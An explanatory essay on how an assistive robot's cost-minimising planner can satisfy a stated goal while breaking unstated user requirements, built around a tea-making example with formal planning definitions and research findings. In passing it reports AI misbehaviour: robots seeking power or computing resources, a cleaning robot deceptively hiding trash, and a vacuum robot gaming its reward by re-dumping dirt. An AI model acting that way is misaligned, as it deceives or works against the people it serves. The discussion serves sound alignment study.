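# When an assistive robot's cheapest plan breaks the user's unstated requirements

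## The tea-making robot and the planning terms behind it

An assistive robot carries out household or care tasks for a person who tells it what result they want. Such a robot can use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to the requested result and normally chooses the one that uses the least time, energy or money. People leave a lot unstated when they ask for things, so a planner given only the request can produce a result that matches it exactly but that the person would reject. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, this is part of the *value alignment problem*, the problem of ensuring that a system pursuing the objective someone gave it also serves what that person really wanted.

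Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, illustrate the problem with a user who asks a household robot to make a cup of tea. The robot's cheapest plan is to brew the closest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user was hoping for tea from good leaves, but either forgot to say so or never considered that anyone might use the poor ones. The user also offers the robot a plan of their own, which involves a ladder the robot cannot climb. "Robot" here means any system that acts on its own, with or without a body.

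The vocabulary of classical planning is well suited to describing exactly what the robot had to work with. Starting with that description helps before asking what information it should have had.

### A kitchen with two jars

Classical planning describes the world with *fluents*, facts that a planner records as true or false and that actions can change. Whether the kettle water is hot is a fluent, but whether two rooms are adjacent normally is not, because nothing the robot does will change it. Nau (2025) calls such properties rigid in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook. A *state* is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and any fluent not in the set is false.

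The tea story includes no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. The cupboard holds a jar of stale leaves at the bottom and a jar of fresh ones on the top shelf. The kettle has just boiled. The robot has a single gripper, on an arm that it can slowly raise along a column to reach the top shelf. Eight fluents are enough to describe this kitchen: `water-hot`, `arm-lowered`, `arm-raised`, `hand-empty`, `holding-stale-jar`, `holding-fresh-jar`, `tea-made` and `fresh-leaves-used`. In the starting state, `water-hot`, `arm-lowered` and `hand-empty` are true and the other five are false.

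An action has *preconditions*, the fluents that must be true before the robot can perform it. It also has *add effects*, the fluents it makes true, *delete effects*, the fluents it makes false, and a cost. The format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. The robot in this kitchen has five actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects | Cost |
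|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise-arm` | `arm-lowered`, `hand-empty` | `arm-raised` | `arm-lowered` | 3 |
| `take-stale-jar` | `arm-lowered`, `hand-empty` | `holding-stale-jar` | `hand-empty` | 1 |
| `take-fresh-jar` | `arm-raised`, `hand-empty` | `holding-fresh-jar` | `hand-empty` | 1 |
| `brew-stale` | `holding-stale-jar`, `water-hot` | `tea-made` | `water-hot` | 2 |
| `brew-fresh` | `holding-fresh-jar`, `water-hot` | `tea-made`, `fresh-leaves-used` | `water-hot` | 2 |

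The planner works out the result of an action by removing the action's delete effects from the current state and adding its add effects. From the starting state, `take-stale-jar` leads to the state {`water-hot`, `arm-lowered`, `holding-stale-jar`}. If a precondition is missing from the current state, the result is undefined and the planner cannot use the action at that point. The starting state, the actions and their effects make up the *robot's model*.

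A *goal* is a partial description of a state. The request for tea becomes the goal {`tea-made`}, and every state that contains `tea-made` satisfies it. The goal doesn't specify where the arm ends up, what is in the gripper or which leaves are in the pot. This is mostly convenient, because even eight fluents allow 256 conceivable states, and someone ordering tea doesn't want to specify details such as the position of the robot's arm.

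A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that satisfies the goal. This kitchen allows exactly two plans, because the robot cannot move its arm or swap jars once it has gripped a jar, and there is only enough hot water for one pot.

| Plan | Actions in order | Total cost | Fluents true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale-leaf plan | `take-stale-jar`, `brew-stale` | 1 + 2 = 3 | `arm-lowered`, `holding-stale-jar`, `tea-made` |
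| Fresh-leaf plan | `raise-arm`, `take-fresh-jar`, `brew-fresh` | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | `arm-raised`, `holding-fresh-jar`, `tea-made`, `fresh-leaves-used` |

An *optimal plan* is one that no other valid plan undercuts, and here that is the stale-leaf plan. The particular costs do not matter much. Mechergui and Sreedharan charge one unit for every action, so that the cost of a plan is simply its length, and on that reckoning the stale leaves still win by two actions to three. (A small trap for anyone consulting the originals: the preprint, Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Goal Alignment* (2023), defines an optimal plan as above, whereas the 2024 text also excludes rivals of equal cost. Read literally, the later wording would leave a kitchen with two equally cheap plans without any optimal plan at all.)

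### The stated goal, the full goal and a test for the gap

The *stated goal*, which Mechergui and Sreedharan write as Gᴴ (the H is for human), contains the conditions the user gave the robot. In the kitchen example, it is {`tea-made`}. The *full goal*, G∗, contains everything the user needs to be true of the result, stated or not. Here it is {`tea-made`, `fresh-leaves-used`}. The *unstated requirement* is what is in G∗ but not in Gᴴ, here `fresh-leaves-used`.

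The fluent `fresh-leaves-used` describes both the tea and how the robot made it. A modeller can usually express other requirements about how the robot reaches a goal in the same way, as fluents of the final state. Things to avoid need one extra step, since a goal lists only what must be true. If the user wants the best cups left alone, the modeller adds a fluent `best-cups-untouched`, true at the start, and has every action that uses those cups delete it.

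With both goals in hand, Mechergui and Sreedharan define misalignment as follows. Let Dᴿ be the robot's fluents and actions, Iᴿ its starting state, and T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) the state that results when the robot carries out the action sequence π from that start. The stated goal Gᴴ is *misaligned* with the full goal G∗ if there is some π for which

T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G∗.

The request for tea is a misaligned goal because the robot can do everything the user said without delivering everything the user needs. The final state of the stale-leaf plan contains `tea-made`, so the plan satisfies Gᴴ, but it does not contain `fresh-leaves-used`, so the plan fails G∗.

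Misalignment in this sense depends on the kitchen as well as the request. If someone throws away the stale jar, the same request becomes safe because the only remaining plan uses fresh leaves. If instead the column jams and the arm cannot rise, the goal remains misaligned and the situation is worse, because no plan can reach the full goal. Even a robot that knew exactly what the user wanted could only report that it was unable to provide it.

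A goal is misaligned if even one plan that achieves it would break the user's requirements, whatever that plan costs. If the fresh leaves were at the bottom of the cupboard and the stale ones on top, the cheapest plan would make excellent tea, but the goal would still be misaligned because the robot could choose a plan that uses the stale leaves. In a real kitchen, with thousands of fluents, almost any short request would fail this strict test, because there is nearly always some way to make tea and ruin something else. A misaligned goal therefore makes failure possible but not certain, and the outcome depends on which of the available plans the robot picks.

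Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, adopt this definition for language models, with a banking chatbot in place of the robot. A customer asks the chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The optimal plan is to pay immediately from the checking account, which drains it and leads to overdraft fees. The rent is paid in the final state, so the stated goal is met, but the customer's full goal also covered the date and the source of the money.

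### Three failures that look similar

Bad tea can reach the table for other reasons, and the remedies differ.

The robot may be unable to do the job. If the kettle were cold and the robot had no way to heat it, no sequence of actions in the table would reach `tea-made`. The definition of misalignment would then not apply, since it requires a plan that achieves the stated goal. A plan may also exist but fail during execution. Nau's examples for a service robot include a gripper that slips on a doorknob, a locked door, and a navigation error that takes the robot to the wrong room. In the tea story, every action has exactly the effect that the robot's model predicts. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, where alignment concerns whether a robot *should* do something in the eyes of the people affected, not whether it *could*.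 In one of their cases, a robot picks up a bag of chips so forcefully that it crushes them. In a planner's model, the action has still succeeded because the robot is holding the bag.

A robot can also misunderstand a request, for example by bringing a box of tea bags when asked for tea. That robot has the wrong goal, whereas the robot with the stale leaves has a correct but incomplete goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude misunderstandings by assuming that Gᴴ is a subset of G∗, which means that the user wants everything they ask for but may leave some requirements unstated. This assumption limits the problem they address, since people do sometimes ask for the wrong thing.

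The tea robot's only objective is `tea-made`, which came from the user. Its failure therefore differs from the kind that attracts most attention, in which a robot pursues a purpose of its own. Sinha and colleagues discuss power seeking, deception and collusion, and explain them as objectives that a robot adopts because they help with its main task, although nobody trained it to have them. For instance, a robot with difficult assignments might try to upgrade its own computing resources.

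Behaviour alone does not always show whether a robot is deceiving its user or planning without one of the user's requirements. Sinha and colleagues list a cleaning robot that sweeps trash under the rug as a case of harmful deception, and it may be one. But a planner whose only goal was to clear the visible floor would do the same if the rug were closer than the bin, even if its model included nothing about what the user would notice. Adding the missing requirement would fix that planner, but it would do little for a robot that was hiding the trash on purpose.

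The word "misaligned" causes some confusion because people apply it to both goals and machines. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He imagines an assistant who buys apples because he believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because the definition concerns motive and the assistant was only mistaken about a fact. By this definition, an aligned AI can serve stale tea. It is harder to say whether the tea robot is aligned in this sense. If it treats the request as evidence of what the user wants and guesses badly about the leaves, it resembles the assistant with the apples. If it treats the request as all that matters, as a bare planner does, it is not trying to find out what the user wants, and Christiano admits that it is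 unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. Mechergui and Sreedharan's term avoids this difficulty because it describes only the goal.

### Older versions of the worry, and what planning leaves out

The worry is older than household robots. In a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales. The lecture, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener adds the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt over a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His explanation is close to the modern one: two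 agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about what that purpose is. Wiener thought speed made this dangerous. Where people cannot step in before the machine has finished, they had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. A pot of tea matters far less, but there too the robot has used up the hot water before anyone tastes the result.

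Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Wiener's warning into a mathematical problem. They use a vacuum robot from a standard textbook to show how people misstate their objectives. If the robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. They propose a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, a number that a *reward function* computes from the situation and their actions, but only the human knows the function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible functions and has a reason to learn, just as the human has a reason to teach. They also compare designing a reward function to designing incentives for an employee. An employee has their own desires, whereas the problem with a machine comes entirely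 from the gap in information, because a designer who could write down the correct reward function could simply program it in.

Mechergui and Sreedharan credit that paper with establishing the modern form of the problem, but they criticize later work for focusing too much on how hard reward functions are to write. Their planning version has no reward functions. A goal is either met or unmet, and every action has one certain outcome, so a single plan is enough to solve a task. They argue that people find goals much easier to state than rewards. If misalignment persists even in this version, the difficulty of writing reward functions cannot be its only cause.

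The problem persists in this simplified setting, as the kitchen example shows, but the simplification limits what the model can represent. An all-or-nothing goal cannot describe a user who prefers fresh leaves but would accept stale ones to avoid a long wait. Classical planning also leaves out chance. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) restores it by using Markov decision processes, in which an action may lead to any of several states with given probabilities. Classical planning further assumes that the robot is the only actor, that nothing changes between its actions, and that it can observe everything relevant. Nau notes that most real environments violate these assumptions, and that this is tolerable as long as the resulting errors are rare and mild.

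For unstated requirements, the most limiting assumption may be that the user and the robot share the same fluents. The kitchen model includes `fresh-leaves-used` because someone thought to add it. Without that fluent, the two plans would differ only in the position of the arm and the jar in the gripper, and nobody could write down the full goal, let alone find that the stated goal falls short of it. Mechergui and Sreedharan regard the assumption as easy to relax and point to existing methods for doing so. They do not assume that the user's beliefs about the robot are correct. The user may be wrong about what the robot can do, where it starts and what its actions will bring about, and they argue that these mistaken beliefs are the foundational cause of misalignment that other work has overlooked.

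## Why users leave requirements unsaid

Besides holding mistaken beliefs about the robot, some users also make incomplete requests because they forget a detail. The tea drinker may know about the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard but forget to mention them that day, in which case a reminder would be enough.

Users can leave a requirement unsaid without having forgotten it, because they have never imagined a plan that would break it. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody who asks for tea specifies that it be made with water, because nobody can picture making it any other way.

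In other cases, the user can imagine the bad outcome but thinks the robot can't cause it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot jumping onto the table. A user who believes this is impossible won't bother to forbid it.

Users may also not know enough about the task to see what it requires. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe a user whose online checkout keeps timing out. The user asks a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software, to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so the new module charges customers twice. The agent has to read the logs first, because the user doesn't know that the request puts customers' money at risk. If the user had known that the module must not repeat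 a successful payment, and had only left this unsaid, the agent could have learned it by asking.

### The tourist and the metro

Tulli and colleagues illustrate the seemingly unavoidable requirement with a tourist who asks an agent for a plan to get to a famous art museum. The tourist has never heard of the city's metro and believes that every route follows the streets, crosses the river and passes certain landmarks in the city centre. If the tourist is looking forward to those landmarks, they have no reason to mention them, because they think any plan will include them.

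The agent's model also includes the metro, and a metro route achieves the stated goal of being at the museum. The tourist arrives on time but sees little of the city on the way.

Tulli and colleagues define a *bottleneck state* as one that every route to the goal must pass through. The city centre is a bottleneck state in the tourist's model but not in the agent's, because the metro runs underneath it. Formally, the two models have the same starting point, destination and places in between, and differ only in what each move can lead to. If the metro were closed, the same request would produce the walk the tourist expected.

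A step can be unavoidable even if the user doesn't want it. The tourist may care about the city centre and be indifferent to the bridge, but the robot can't tell this from the request. Tulli and colleagues therefore treat the bottleneck states in the user's model only as candidates for what the user wants.

### Why brevity is normally good communication

The tourist was following a normal rule of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity governed by maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists two under the heading of Quantity, which are to say as much as the exchange requires and to say no more than that. Listeners count on speakers to do this. The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature* compares the maxims to contractual obligations, because breaking one has consequences but does not refute it. For example, a guest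 who asks for tea "made with water, please" is giving more information than the host needs, so the host will wonder why the guest mentioned the water.

How much a speaker needs to say depends on *common ground*, the knowledge that both parties have and know they share. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) includes test scenarios for some of what people leave to common ground when they instruct AI agents, including accessibility needs, privacy boundaries and catastrophic risks. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) applies the work of the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan to such agents. In this account, people build common ground as they talk, through clarification, acknowledgement, evidence of understanding and repair. A robot that answers "OK, making tea" has acknowledged the request but has not shown that it understood it.

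The maxim of quantity fails when the listener is choosing from a different set of options than the speaker has in mind. A condition is worth stating only if it rules something out. Suppose a user believes that both jars in the kitchen hold fresh leaves. For this user, the goals {`tea-made`} and {`tea-made`, `fresh-leaves-used`} allow the same plans, so there seems to be no reason to state the second condition. But the planner searches every sequence of actions in its own model, where the cheaper of the two plans uses stale leaves, and the second condition would have ruled that plan out.

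Many locals would make the same mistake and recommend the metro, but they usually have some idea of what visitors don't know and can ask whether the tourist would rather walk. A planner alone has no record of which options the user has considered.

A user who says more risks saying something without enough evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the maxims can conflict, so that a speaker has to choose between taking this risk and saying too little. The user who supplied a tea plan involving a ladder in effect took the risk, since they did not know whether the robot could climb. A full list of expectations would also be very long. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan observe that communicating one may be inefficient, particularly where the number of possible states is very large or infinite.

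### Three mismatches between user and machine

Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-Aware AI*, writes that a user and an AI system can differ in knowledge, inferential capabilities and vocabulary. Sreedharan compares this to the "double empathy problem", a theory that autistic people's difficulty in social interaction comes partly from differences in communication style between autistic and non-autistic people. On that view, the gap between user and system depends on both of them.

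The user and the agent know different things in both the tourist example and the ladder example, where the robot can't climb the user's ladder. Once the agent mentions the metro, the tourist can say that they would rather walk.

A mismatch in reasoning can remain even when the user and the robot know the same facts. A user might know where both jars are, how slowly the arm rises and that the robot picks the cheapest plan, and still not work out that together these lead to stale tea. *Expectation Alignment* mentions two limits on people's reasoning: they handle probabilities badly, and they may overlook some of the ways a robot could violate an expectation. In such cases, the robot can help by simulating its plan and describing the result before it starts.

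Missing vocabulary is the hardest of the three causes to address. Without the fluent `fresh-leaves-used`, the robot can neither plan for leaf quality nor ask about it. In the formal model of Mechergui and Sreedharan, a query takes one fluent from the robot's list and returns whether it belongs to the full goal, so the robot can't ask about a fluent that isn't on the list. The other two remedies don't help either. Telling the tourist about the metro works because both parties have a concept of trains, and describing a predicted result works only if the description includes the part that matters.

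The robot might still discover the requirement indirectly. Its model records which jar is in the gripper, so it could ask whether the user minds which jar it takes, and a user who knows what is in each would say yes. But the robot would learn a preference for a jar rather than for its contents, so it would keep using that jar even if someone refilled it with old leaves.

### What experts got wrong, and what users leave out

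Earlier evidence about badly stated objectives came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with research experience or advanced training in the field, 17 of them PhD students, an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible.

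Participants wrote the reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, would have been enough, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate. Of the 30 submitted reward functions, 25 (83%) led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) did when they were in opposite corners.

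One participant's reasoning shows how this happened. The participant assigned a reward of 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. Because they thought quenching thirst mattered more than satisfying hunger, they assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. Under those rewards, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever. Most participants (83%) similarly ranked the states by how good they were, but only 30% remarked that a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time.

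The participants in this study knew the whole task, including the food, but misjudged what an optimiser would do with their description of it. This makes the study evidence of a mismatch in reasoning, not of omission. It also covers only one toy problem, which was hard enough that the researchers shrank the grid after the first 12 sessions. The effect of the layout does carry over to household requests, though. Many of the reward functions worked in one arrangement of the grid and failed in another, just as a request for tea is safe when the kitchen has no stale leaves but can fail when it does.

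More recently, Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 randomly sampled sessions between users and coding agents, averaging 17 user turns each. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something important about the scope, implementation, checking or delivery of the work. The annotators judged that in those sessions the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them. Their evidence included errors and results that appeared during the session, so the agent might have inferred fewer at the start. The figures also mix requirements that users had from the start with ones they formed on seeing the work. As Long and Chilton note, people may not know exactly what they want until they see what a system produces.

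A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents' performance on fully specified tasks and on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents paused to request information. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. Leaf quality is a constraint, so a robot that has not been told about it will normally still finish the job. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes a similar problem in three agents that write research reports. Given an underspecified query, they may return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without signalling that information was missing. The user then sees none of the confusion that would prompt a correction in conversation.

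### Should users simply specify better?

When Liu and colleagues gave eight frontier models a full list of requirements for software and research tasks, the models met between 84% and 94% of them. With a partial instruction, they met between 42% and 69% at the first attempt. Better instructions would therefore prevent much of this loss, if users could write them.

People can also learn to write requirements. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 novices either to practise stating requirements, with automated feedback, or to take conventional training in prompt writing. Scores rose by 20% in the first group and 1% in the second. However, the assessment asked participants to work out an application's requirements from examples of the finished application in use. This fairly tested whether they could put into words what they could already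 see, but it gives little evidence about whether the same training would make a tourist think of the metro.

Longer instructions can also be harder to follow. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks, including giving travel advice. When a requirement was stated on its own, models satisfied it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Those models date from 2024. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models follow full specifications well, although the tasks in that study had only five requirements each.

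The study's findings about what developers write down are probably less dated. Yang and colleagues counted a model as guessing an unstated requirement if its outputs met the requirement at least 98% of the time. Models guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing developers' prompts, so much of what developers had stated was unnecessary. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances, such as a reminder about visas for international trips. Yang and colleagues explain that developers typically start with a short prompt, look at some outputs and add instructions where something has gone wrong. If developers test only domestic trips, they see no reason to add an instruction about visas.

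Telling users to be thorough therefore helps most when they have forgotten a requirement. Rereading a request won't reveal what is missing to someone who has never considered the alternative. They could try to guard against everything, but they would have to guess what the robot can do, and their list would fill up with details about water and cups and rules such as not jumping on tables.

### Why "is that all?" fails

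Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking the user "are you sure you only need me to achieve Gᴴ?", where Gᴴ is the stated goal, is bound to fail. The user answers from the same beliefs that produced the request. The tourist who believes that every route passes the landmarks will sincerely say yes, they only need to get to the museum.

Their alternative is a question about one particular fact, such as "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" The robot supplies the possibility that the user could not think of, so the user only has to react to it. Tulli and colleagues likewise expect users only to recognise a state they want when the agent names it, not to list all their implicit subgoals in advance. A specific question also reveals what the robot is considering, so a user who hears about waterless tea will probably start to wonder what else it might do and may volunteer the point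 about the leaves.

Long and Chilton give a more ordinary example. A user at Columbia University in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent asks whether a flight from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would work. The user replies that JFK is fine too if it saves at least $100. Asking "Anything else?" probably wouldn't have revealed this trade-off between money and travel time, because the user had no reason to work it out until the agent gave them a concrete offer to improve on.

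The agent has to ask about something the user can judge. In the payment case, a user who believes that timed-out payments never went through may not see why the agent is asking whether the retry module should check for an earlier charge. The user needs no technical knowledge to answer "Would you mind if some customers paid twice?", but the agent can only think to ask that after reading the logs.

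The case for specific questions rests more on argument and examples than on tests with people. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments, a simulated user always answers correctly, whereas a real person may misunderstand or dismiss an odd question. The robot also has to limit how many specific questions it asks. A robot with thousands of fluents could ask about the water, the cup, the spoon and the position of its own arm, and most users would stop answering long before it asked about the tea leaves.

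## Why minimising cost picks the wrong ingredient

Until the robot learns about the tea leaves, by asking or some other way, it chooses a jar by cost alone, because neither the stated goal nor the action costs account for leaf quality. If the jars stood side by side, both plans would cost the same, and an arbitrary detail of the software, such as the order in which it lists the robot's actions, would determine which leaves went into the pot.

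Minimising cost excludes some requirements entirely. If an action has any cost and a plan would still reach the stated goal without it, the plan cannot be optimal, because deleting the action would lower the total cost. An optimal plan for {`tea-made`} therefore never includes warming the pot or wiping up a spill, unless the tea depends on it. Choosing a jar is different, because the robot has to open one jar or another. Whether the jar in the lowest-cost plan is a good choice depends on how the household stores its tea.

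### Five jars, stored in three ways

Suppose a kitchen has five jars of tea leaves, placed one, two, three, four and five steps from the robot. Each step costs 1, and the rest of the job costs the same whichever jar the robot uses. From nearest to farthest, the leaves rate 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10 on a ten-point freshness scale, and the user considers anything below 5 stale. Two of the five jars are stale, so a robot that chose at random would serve stale tea 40% of the time.

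In a *shuffled* kitchen, every arrangement of the jars is equally likely, so the nearest jar is stale 40% of the time, as often as a jar picked at random. In an *out-of-reach* kitchen, the household puts its best leaves furthest away. The qualities run 2, 4, 7, 9, 10 from near to far, and the cheapest plan always makes stale tea. In a *favourites-first* kitchen, the order is reversed, and the cheapest plan always uses the best leaves.

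The effect of comparing more jars differs in the same way. The table gives the chance of serving stale tea for a robot that compares a random sample of the jars and takes the nearest one in the sample.

| Jars the robot compares | Shuffled | Out-of-reach | Favourites-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 40% | 100% | 0% |

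In the out-of-reach kitchen, a more thorough search makes the tea worse. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies the law in AI training and distinguishes a weak regime, where optimising a stand-in objective further becomes useless, from a strong regime, where it becomes harmful. For leaf quality, the shuffled kitchen resembles the weak regime and the out-of-reach kitchen resembles the strong one.

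People tend to keep what they use most within their own easy reach, so a kitchen that is favourites-first for them may not be for a robot. A jar at a convenient height for a standing adult may be a long way up for a robot with a low arm, and the leaves that nobody wants may be lower down, where the robot finds them first. In the tea story, the poor leaves were at the bottom of the cupboard.

### Several omissions at once

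A request usually leaves more than one requirement unstated. If a user has five unstated requirements, and the robot's plan meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten requirements, the probability falls to about 35%. To meet all five 90% of the time, the robot would have to meet each one about 98% of the time.

This result depends on whether the requirements fail independently. All five would hold 90% of the time if they always failed together, but only half the time if no two ever did. Minimising cost can also make them fail together. When each requirement needs an extra action that the stated goal does not, such as rinsing the cup, the optimal plan leaves out all of those actions, and the chance of satisfying the user is zero.

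### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of what happens in the out-of-reach kitchen. They describe the world by L numerical attributes, and the user's utility U rises continuously with each one. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that also rises with each attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and keeps increasing it for as long as it can.

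Their preliminary result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. The proof is that if one of these attributes were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

An attribute can reach its floor without disaster, since the floor may be acceptable. The main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. It concerns the set of possible states that give the user at least some level of utility u. Suppose this set is *compact* for every u, however low, which means loosely that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy ignores, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that the user's utility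 eventually falls to u or below. Conversely, if compactness fails for some u, there are incomplete proxies for which no such guarantee exists. Diminishing returns are the natural reason for compactness to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, it is enough that each further unit of an attribute brings less utility for the resources it uses.

The paper's worked example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, maximising it sets those two to about 7.07 each and the other two to 0, and utility falls to about 14.1. The loss is substantial but limited, because unlimited losses require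 attributes that can fall much further.

A kitchen satisfies only some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Does it hold in the kitchen? |
|---|---|
| Attributes vary continuously | Time and water temperature do, but the robot has to take one jar or another |
| More of each attribute is always better | Mostly. Tea can be too strong, but a modeller can use closeness to the ideal strength instead |
| At the resource limit, giving up some of one attribute buys more of another | Yes in the out-of-reach kitchen. No in the favourites-first kitchen, where worse leaves take more steps to fetch |
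| Ignored attributes can fall very low | Not leaf quality, since the worst result is a bad cup of tea. Burns and fires are another matter |
| The robot improves its proxy without end | No. It makes one pot by the cheapest plan and stops |

The exchange argument still applies here because it requires only that the robot can trade leaf quality for fewer steps. If worse leaves save steps, an optimal plan will use them. However, the conclusion about arbitrarily large losses does not apply to a single pot of tea.

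In the same model, an incomplete objective can still help the user. If the robot may waste resources, the user's safest policy is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. But the robot might lower an ignored attribute only when this frees resources for an attribute in the proxy, and make only small changes before the user revises the proxy. In that case, a proxy containing the attributes that matter most to the user at that moment makes the user better off. By this reasoning, a tea drinker who could add only one condition should choose the one whose loss would bother them most relative to the effort the robot saves by ignoring it.

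### How many steps is good tea worth?

The theorem treats attributes as matters of degree, whereas the full goal in the tea example is all-or-nothing. Both kinds of requirement exist. For someone with a severe milk allergy, no saving in steps makes up for milk in the tea. Leaf quality is usually something people will trade, and a user's utility for a jar can then take the form

U = q − w·d,

where q is the quality of the leaves, d is the distance in steps and w is the weight on effort, the number of quality points the user would give up to save the robot one step. The best jar in the out-of-reach kitchen depends on w.

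| Weight on effort, w | Best jar for the user | Its quality |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Five steps away | 10 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Four steps away | 9 |
| Between 2 and 2.5 | Three steps away | 7 |
| Above 2.5 | Nearest | 2 |

A planner that counts steps alone is therefore right only for a user in a great hurry. The jar two steps away is never the best choice, because however much the user cares about saving steps, either the nearest jar or the one three steps away is better.

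Planning researchers call a condition like this a *soft goal*. The planner may leave it unmet, but the plan then loses the goal's value. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) defines a plan's utility as the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the plan's cost. In the original two-jar kitchen, the stale-leaf plan costs 3 and the fresh-leaf plan costs 6. If `tea-made` remains compulsory and `fresh-leaves-used` becomes a soft goal worth v, the stale-leaf plan has a utility of −3 and the fresh-leaf plan has a utility of v − 6, so the robot should fetch the fresh leaves when v is more than 3.

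Keyder and Geffner show that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can handle this without changing its search. For each soft goal, the modeller adds a compulsory dummy goal and two actions that can achieve it at the end of the plan. The "collect" action is free but requires the soft goal to be true. The "forgo" action is available when the soft goal is false and costs as much as the soft goal is worth. With v = 5, the fresh-leaf plan still costs 6 and the stale-leaf plan now costs 3 + 5 = 8, so the planner chooses fresh leaves once the model includes a penalty for stale ones. On 180 competition problems, the best of the ordinary planners they tried solved 78 in this converted form, against 71 for the best planner built specially for soft goals.

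Later corrections can also supply a missing cost term. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) trained a model that turns a spoken-style instruction, such as "stay away from" an object, into an extra cost term for a robot arm. The arm's planner, which used straight-line distance to the target as its cost, failed 6.4% of the time in simulation. One instruction fixed 81% of those failures, and a second raised the total to 93%. The difficulty was mostly that the planner got stuck behind obstacles, so the result is better evidence that instructions can add useful cost terms than that they can capture unstated preferences. Someone also has to notice the problem before correcting it.

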